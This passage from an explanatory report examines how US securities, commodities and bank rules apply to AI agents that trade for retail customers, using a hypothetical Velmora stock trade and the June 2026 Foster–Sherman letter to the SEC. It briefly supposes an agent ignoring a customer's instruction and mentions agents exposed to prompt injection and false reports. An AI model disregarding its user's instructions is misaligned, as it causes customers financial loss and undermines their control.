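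According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026), SEC staff set out 12 conditions in April under which companies that provide certain trading interfaces need not register as brokers. The software must have no discretionary functions, and the staff offered no relief to companies that recommend investments or take or route orders. The statement covers only crypto asset securities, so it does not apply to Velmora shares, but similar reasoning would count against exempting the provider of an agent that picks the stock and the quantity itself.

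The customer could also sue the maker or the developer under ordinary state law, for instance for negligence or false advertising. But software contracts usually limit the seller's liability, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that caused only financial loss. It is also likely that few people would hire a lawyer to recover $960.

### What a broker's terms can change

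Brokers' terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. Under Robinhood's launch terms, customers must review their account activity, monitor their positions and make sure the agent works as intended. Robinhood does not audit outside agents and accepts no responsibility for losses from their decisions. It told Adoni (*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, 2026) that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. Another broker, tastytrade, makes customers responsible for all orders, including any that an agent places unattended.

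Under these terms, customers have to monitor a system that Robinhood warns may be difficult to monitor in real time. Many of them chose the system so that they would not have to watch the market.

Under the terms, the customer would probably bear the $960 loss, but the broker would still have its legal duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it or FINRA's rules. If the mistaken order for 1,600 shares had reached the market because the broker had no working credit limit, the SEC could penalise the broker whatever the customer had signed.

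A penalty would not necessarily compensate the customer. Courts generally do not let customers sue directly over breaches of FINRA's rules, and most brokerage contracts require disputes to go to arbitration. The customer could argue in arbitration that the broker was negligent and use the broken rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done.

Robinhood also promises in its announcement that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what it did, and help resolve the dispute. The review could show that the agent ignored an instruction, but Robinhood does not promise to refund the customer's loss.

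### Other federal rules and guidance

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that dealt more directly with AI. Brokers and advisers would have had to identify conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. An app that encouraged frequent trading because the broker earned more from it would have been an obvious example of such a conflict. Firms objected that the proposal was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

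The proposal's withdrawal probably made little difference to the Velmora trade. The proposal concerned technology that a firm uses with its own investors, so it would have applied more readily to an agent in a broker's app than to one a customer connects from outside.

The CFTC regulates futures and many prediction-market contracts, which matter more as brokers extend agents beyond shares. In December 2024, its staff reminded exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. A company that gives paid advice on futures generally has to register with the CFTC unless its advice is standardised. That exemption would not cover an agent that trades a customer's account or tailors its advice to the customer's positions. In July, LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) described the SEC and the CFTC as still building their frameworks for governing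 AI.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard for model risk management for more than a decade. Ren and colleagues report that the new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

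Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects to the exclusion because SR 11-7 treated novelty and complexity as reasons for more care. The exclusion may be temporary, since the regulators have promised a separate request for information on the technologies it covers. For now, British banks have clearer expectations under the PRA's SS1/23 than American banks do.

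Despite the exclusion, banks that use LLMs have a general duty to operate safely and soundly, so examiners can criticise a bank for running an unsafe trading agent. The guidance still covers banks' conventional models. A bank's brokerage business must also follow the SEC's and FINRA's rules. Independent brokers such as Robinhood were never subject to the bank guidance, so the exclusion does not affect their customers.

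### The Foster–Sherman letter

On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about AI agents that trade for retail investors. Their letter contains 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). The table groups these questions and compares them with existing rules.

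| Questions | What the lawmakers asked | What existing rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Did the SEC consult brokers and AI companies before the launch, or formally approve it? | Only the SEC can answer fully |
| 3 and 5 | Which guardrails does it require or recommend, such as funding limits, trade approval and logs? | Credit, price and size checks, but no approval of each trade |
| 4, 7 and 8 | What do AI developers owe investors, and when must they or their agents register? | General tests for brokers and advisers, with none specific to agents |
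| 6 | Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? | Order checks stay the same, but the best-interest duty depends on a recommendation |
| 9 and 12 | Can these models comply with securities law, and has the SEC assessed false information and prompt injection? | No required test of a customer's agent before it trades |
| 10 | What rules govern AI developers' use or sale of investors' data? | SEC privacy rules bind brokers, but not an unregistered developer |
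| 11 | Has the SEC studied whether similar agents could herd or make prices more volatile? | Trading pauses that apply to everyone |
| 13 | Does the SEC have enough authority, or must Congress act? | Disputed |

The lawmakers also encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal. They asked for written answers by 31 July.

The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no response by 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately, and it did not have to answer at all, because the letter was a request and not a subpoena. The post also notes that Atkins's July statement on the SEC's regulatory agenda announced no rule on agentic trading.

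The SEC has since addressed AI and brokers' duties only in general terms. Its examination priorities, published in October, include new reviews of how brokers comply with Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, 2026). The same month, the SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026).

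### Whether the existing rules are enough

A month before the letter, Atkins (2026) argued in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that regulators should rely on existing principles rather than create an entirely new regime for AI. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use because rules tied to today's technology would become outdated.

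The rules described above give this view a good deal of support. The Market Access Rule does not mention AI, but it would have stopped the order for 1,600 shares. The fraud rules cover every trader, brokers cannot escape their duties by contract, and the definition of an adviser is broad enough to include many companies that sell agents. Even the advocacy group Better Markets accepts that existing law goes "a long way" if regulators choose to use it.

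New restrictions could also backfire. Robinhood introduced its official connection partly to replace the workarounds and unofficial connections that customers' agents already used. If a strict rule led brokers to withdraw their official connections, some customers would probably return to those methods and lose the protection of a dedicated account.

The weak point in Atkins's principle is that it can be unclear who "deployed" an agent. As elmerdata.ai argues, responsibility is clear when a broker builds and supplies the agent, but not when the broker provides the account, another company supplies the agent and the customer connects the two. Each can then say that one of the others deployed it. Better Markets proposes that harmed consumers should have a claim against the institution that deployed the system, which could then recover money from its suppliers. That would work well for an agent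 in a broker's app, but it doesn't settle who deployed an outside agent.

Unregistered developers are also difficult to supervise. The SEC can examine registered brokers and advisers, but Better Markets points out that, unlike bank regulators, the agency cannot examine outside technology suppliers. It can sue an unregistered company for fraud after investors lose money, but it has no routine way to check beforehand how the company tests its agent or handles model updates.

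Existing rules are weakest against the combined effects of trades in many accounts. If thousands of customers' agents each bought 160 Velmora shares after the same false report, every order would pass the Market Access Rule's checks on the individual customer. The broker must also limit its own total exposure, but that limit may not stop the orders, because the customers are paying with their own cash.

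Regulators could study such a surge afterwards in the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of American stock and options orders. It would show who bought and when, but not which model each agent used.

The SEC could settle much of the uncertainty about individual trades without a new law, by stating when an agent's maker counts as an adviser and which duties a broker keeps when a customer connects an outside agent. The combined effect of many agents is harder to address because regulators would first need to know which orders came from the same model. For outside agents, that information would have to come from customers or from companies the SEC does not regulate.
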